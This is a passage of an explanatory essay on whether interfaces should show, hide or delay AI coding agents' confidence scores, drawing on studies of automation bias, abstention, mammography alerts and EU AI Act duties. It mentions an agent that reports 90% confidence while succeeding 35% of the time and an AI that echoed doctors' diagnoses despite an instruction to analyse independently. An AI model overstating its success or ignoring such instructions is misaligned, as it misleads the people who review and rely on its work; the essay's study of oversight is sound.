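Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or photographs and could see the AI's advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. For some people, the learned policy chose when to show the advice. The others asked for it when they wanted it. With photographs, the policy group was right more often (80%, compared with 77%). With emails, the two groups did about equally well (82% and 83%).

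One reason may be that people were less willing to follow email advice they hadn't asked for. On emails that the policy would have selected, they followed unrequested advice 85% of the time and requested advice 96% of the time. If people had always followed the advice the policy showed them, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. But people probably request advice when they are unsure and ready to take it, so the lower rate for unrequested advice doesn't prove that showing advice unasked makes people less likely to follow it.

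These experiments showed or hid an AI's answer, but nobody has run the same test on an agent's confidence scores. A team could run it by hiding the score on a random half of its tasks and comparing the payoffs. If payoffs vary by about 50 from task to task, the team would need about 32 tasks in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 35. Detecting a gain of 6 would take about 1,100 tasks in each half, so only a provider or a large company could measure small effects.

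### Keeping a review independent

A score can also bias a review that is supposed to be independent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment was designed to mislead them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

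Experience may protect readers from being misled by false AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without an AI that gave false findings on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

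An engineer can protect her review from the influence of the agent's stated confidence by judging the patch first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, withholding an AI's recommendation or making people commit to a judgement first reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, where three measures of this kind failed.

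Judging first doesn't stop people from changing their minds afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone, then another after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, the second estimate put a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's, and experts moved towards the AI whether this made their estimates better or worse. Combining the two may give a better single estimate, but a team that wants a second opinion from the engineer needs the verdict she gave before seeing the score, so the interface should save that verdict.

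Hiding the AI's opinion until people have answered can also reduce accuracy when the AI is the better judge. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so drawing doctors towards its opinion early was likely to help.

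In the same trial, the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI. When it had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its own list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. An engineer who asks a second agent to review a patch should therefore leave her own opinion and the first agent's confidence out of the request.

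### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

Seeing an AI's confidence scores can also affect people's later work. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from a person's details whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence also averaged 80%, while people alone were right about 64% of the time.

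In the second stage, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. People always gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's in that stage, so judging first didn't prevent the drift. Seeing the AI's confidence scores on earlier questions seems to have been enough to cause it. The drift happened whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

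About three quarters of the participants were already too confident in themselves but less confident than the AI. For them, moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. Before participants encountered the AI, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but that link had almost disappeared by the second stage.

An engineer who reads "90%" all day may likewise come to feel surer of her own work without getting better at it, and then keep tasks she should delegate. Feedback reduced the drift in the experiment. Among people who learned after each prediction whether they were right, confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. But every group worked with the AI, so practice may have caused some of the change.

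### Scores that can't change the decision

Given her costs, the engineer delegates the task and checks the result whether the agent's corrected confidence is 55% or 80%. If all of an agent's corrected scores for some kind of task fall between 50% and 83%, she can delegate and check every time without seeing the scores. She also doesn't need to see them if her company requires a full review of every change to a live service.

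Such confidence scores can still do harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and the engineer normally catches every failure. If reassuring scores make her miss a fifth of the failures, she misses a failure on 6% of tasks. Each missed failure costs her 60, so the scores cost her 3.6 per task on average.

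### Hiding the score or withholding the work

Hiding a score leaves the agent's work available, but an agent can also abstain, giving no answer at all. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how abstention affects people's response to the answers they do get. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, each time choosing an option before an AI responded. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

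| Participants | Advice every time | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 with the highest opinion of their financial skills | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% (difference not significant) |

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. The experts also found the AI less of a burden when it sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 2 points of the rise in acceptance. People's opinion of their own skills mattered, but their actual accuracy made no significant difference.

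All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. Accepting more advice from an agent that fails on 65% of its tasks could be harmful. The AI also abstained at random, so the study measured how people react to abstention but not the benefit of withholding the AI's worst answers.

An agent that abstains after finishing the work can withhold something useful. The login patch described earlier was worth checking despite its 44% chance of working, so withholding it for its low score would leave the engineer 7.6 worse off. The agent would do better to abstain before starting, and only if its early estimates can identify the tasks it will fail.

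Users can also read meaning into a missing score. If the interface shows only high scores, an experienced user will learn to read a blank as a low one, while a new user may think nothing is wrong. Giacchetta and colleagues' policy avoids this by deciding whether to hide advice from the features of the case that people can already see, not from the content of the advice. A provider could similarly hide every score for one kind of task.

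### Showing the score later, or using it to choose what to check

Hospitals already use an AI alert that appears only after a person has made a judgement. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. When the software classified a scan as highly suspicious, it did not show this to the radiologist at first. If the radiologist then judged the scan normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

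Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women whose scans they read with AI support. They accepted it in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Two radiologists read every scan, so the other might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they didn't call back more women for further tests. These figures adjust for differences between the groups, but radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

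An interface for coding agents could work the same way. The engineer would read the patch and record her verdict. The interface would then show the agent's score only if it conflicted with that verdict. She would get few interruptions, and each would give her a specific reason to look again.

Software can also use the score to decide which work gets checked, without showing it to anyone. With the second agent in the earlier example, it could get an estimate before any work starts, delegate the 30 promising tasks and leave the other 70 to the engineer. She would get 66 per task without having to interpret a number. Similarly, the best policy in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky uses the AI alone where it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction adds almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the work.

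This works only if the scores separate success from failure, which someone has to keep testing. The software should also send some high-scoring work for review at random, or reviewers will learn that every patch they receive is suspect.

The German software also used scores this way, but visibly. It tagged more than half of the scans "normal" before anyone read them, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. That saves time if the tags are right, but in the AI-supported group, the screening programme still found cancer in 20 women whose scans were tagged normal. A hidden tag could set the order of work without encouraging radiologists to hurry.

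### The case against hiding

Removing a percentage doesn't remove the agent's other signals of confidence. If the interface deletes "90%" from a message that begins "I've fixed the login bug", the engineer still reads a claim of success, and a long, assured explanation will make it more persuasive. She may trust the patch more than if it had a score of 60% beside it. A provider that hides the score also has to make the agent write plainly about what it tested, and should compare the whole message with and without the score.

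Hiding scores also prevents people from learning how to interpret them. People in the moving-dots experiment could learn to correct an overconfident AI because they saw its confidence as well as the results. The interface can reveal each score after the engineer has decided and the outcome is known, so that she can learn from the score without it influencing her decision.

The most serious objection to hiding scores is that a provider that profits from more delegation could remove low ones while claiming to protect users from confusion. Delegators would have little way to tell, especially if the provider also withheld the success rate. Before accepting hidden scores, a customer should ask for the provider's rule for hiding them, the test results that justify the rule, and access to every score in the log.

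Letting people request a hidden score is a reasonable compromise. In Giacchetta and colleagues' email study, people who decided for themselves when to see the advice did as well as those who left it to the policy. But this option isn't a complete safeguard, because in the photograph experiments, the people who most needed to check their adviser were the least likely to pay for feedback.

The reasons for hiding a percentage don't apply to a known gap in the work. If the agent reports "I didn't test expired sessions," the engineer knows what to check, so she should see that note even if she never sees a score.

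### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will limit how much some providers can hide. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for high-risk AI systems to state the expected level of accuracy, how the provider measured it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also contain what the organisation using the system needs to interpret its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a system to stay aware of automation bias (over-reliance on a system's output) and to interpret, disregard or override the output.

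Neither article mentions a confidence score for each output, so a provider could probably hide such scores if people can interpret the output properly without them. But it couldn't hide the system's overall accuracy. In the example of the agent that always reports 90%, the engineer would have to be able to find out that its overall accuracy is 35%.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since warning people about an overconfident AI hardly improved their decisions in the city-photograph experiment. A test with planted errors would show whether overseers catch more of them when the score is visible or when it is hidden.

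These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An agent that repairs an ordinary login service would probably not count as high-risk, so the engineer may have to ask for the success rate herself.
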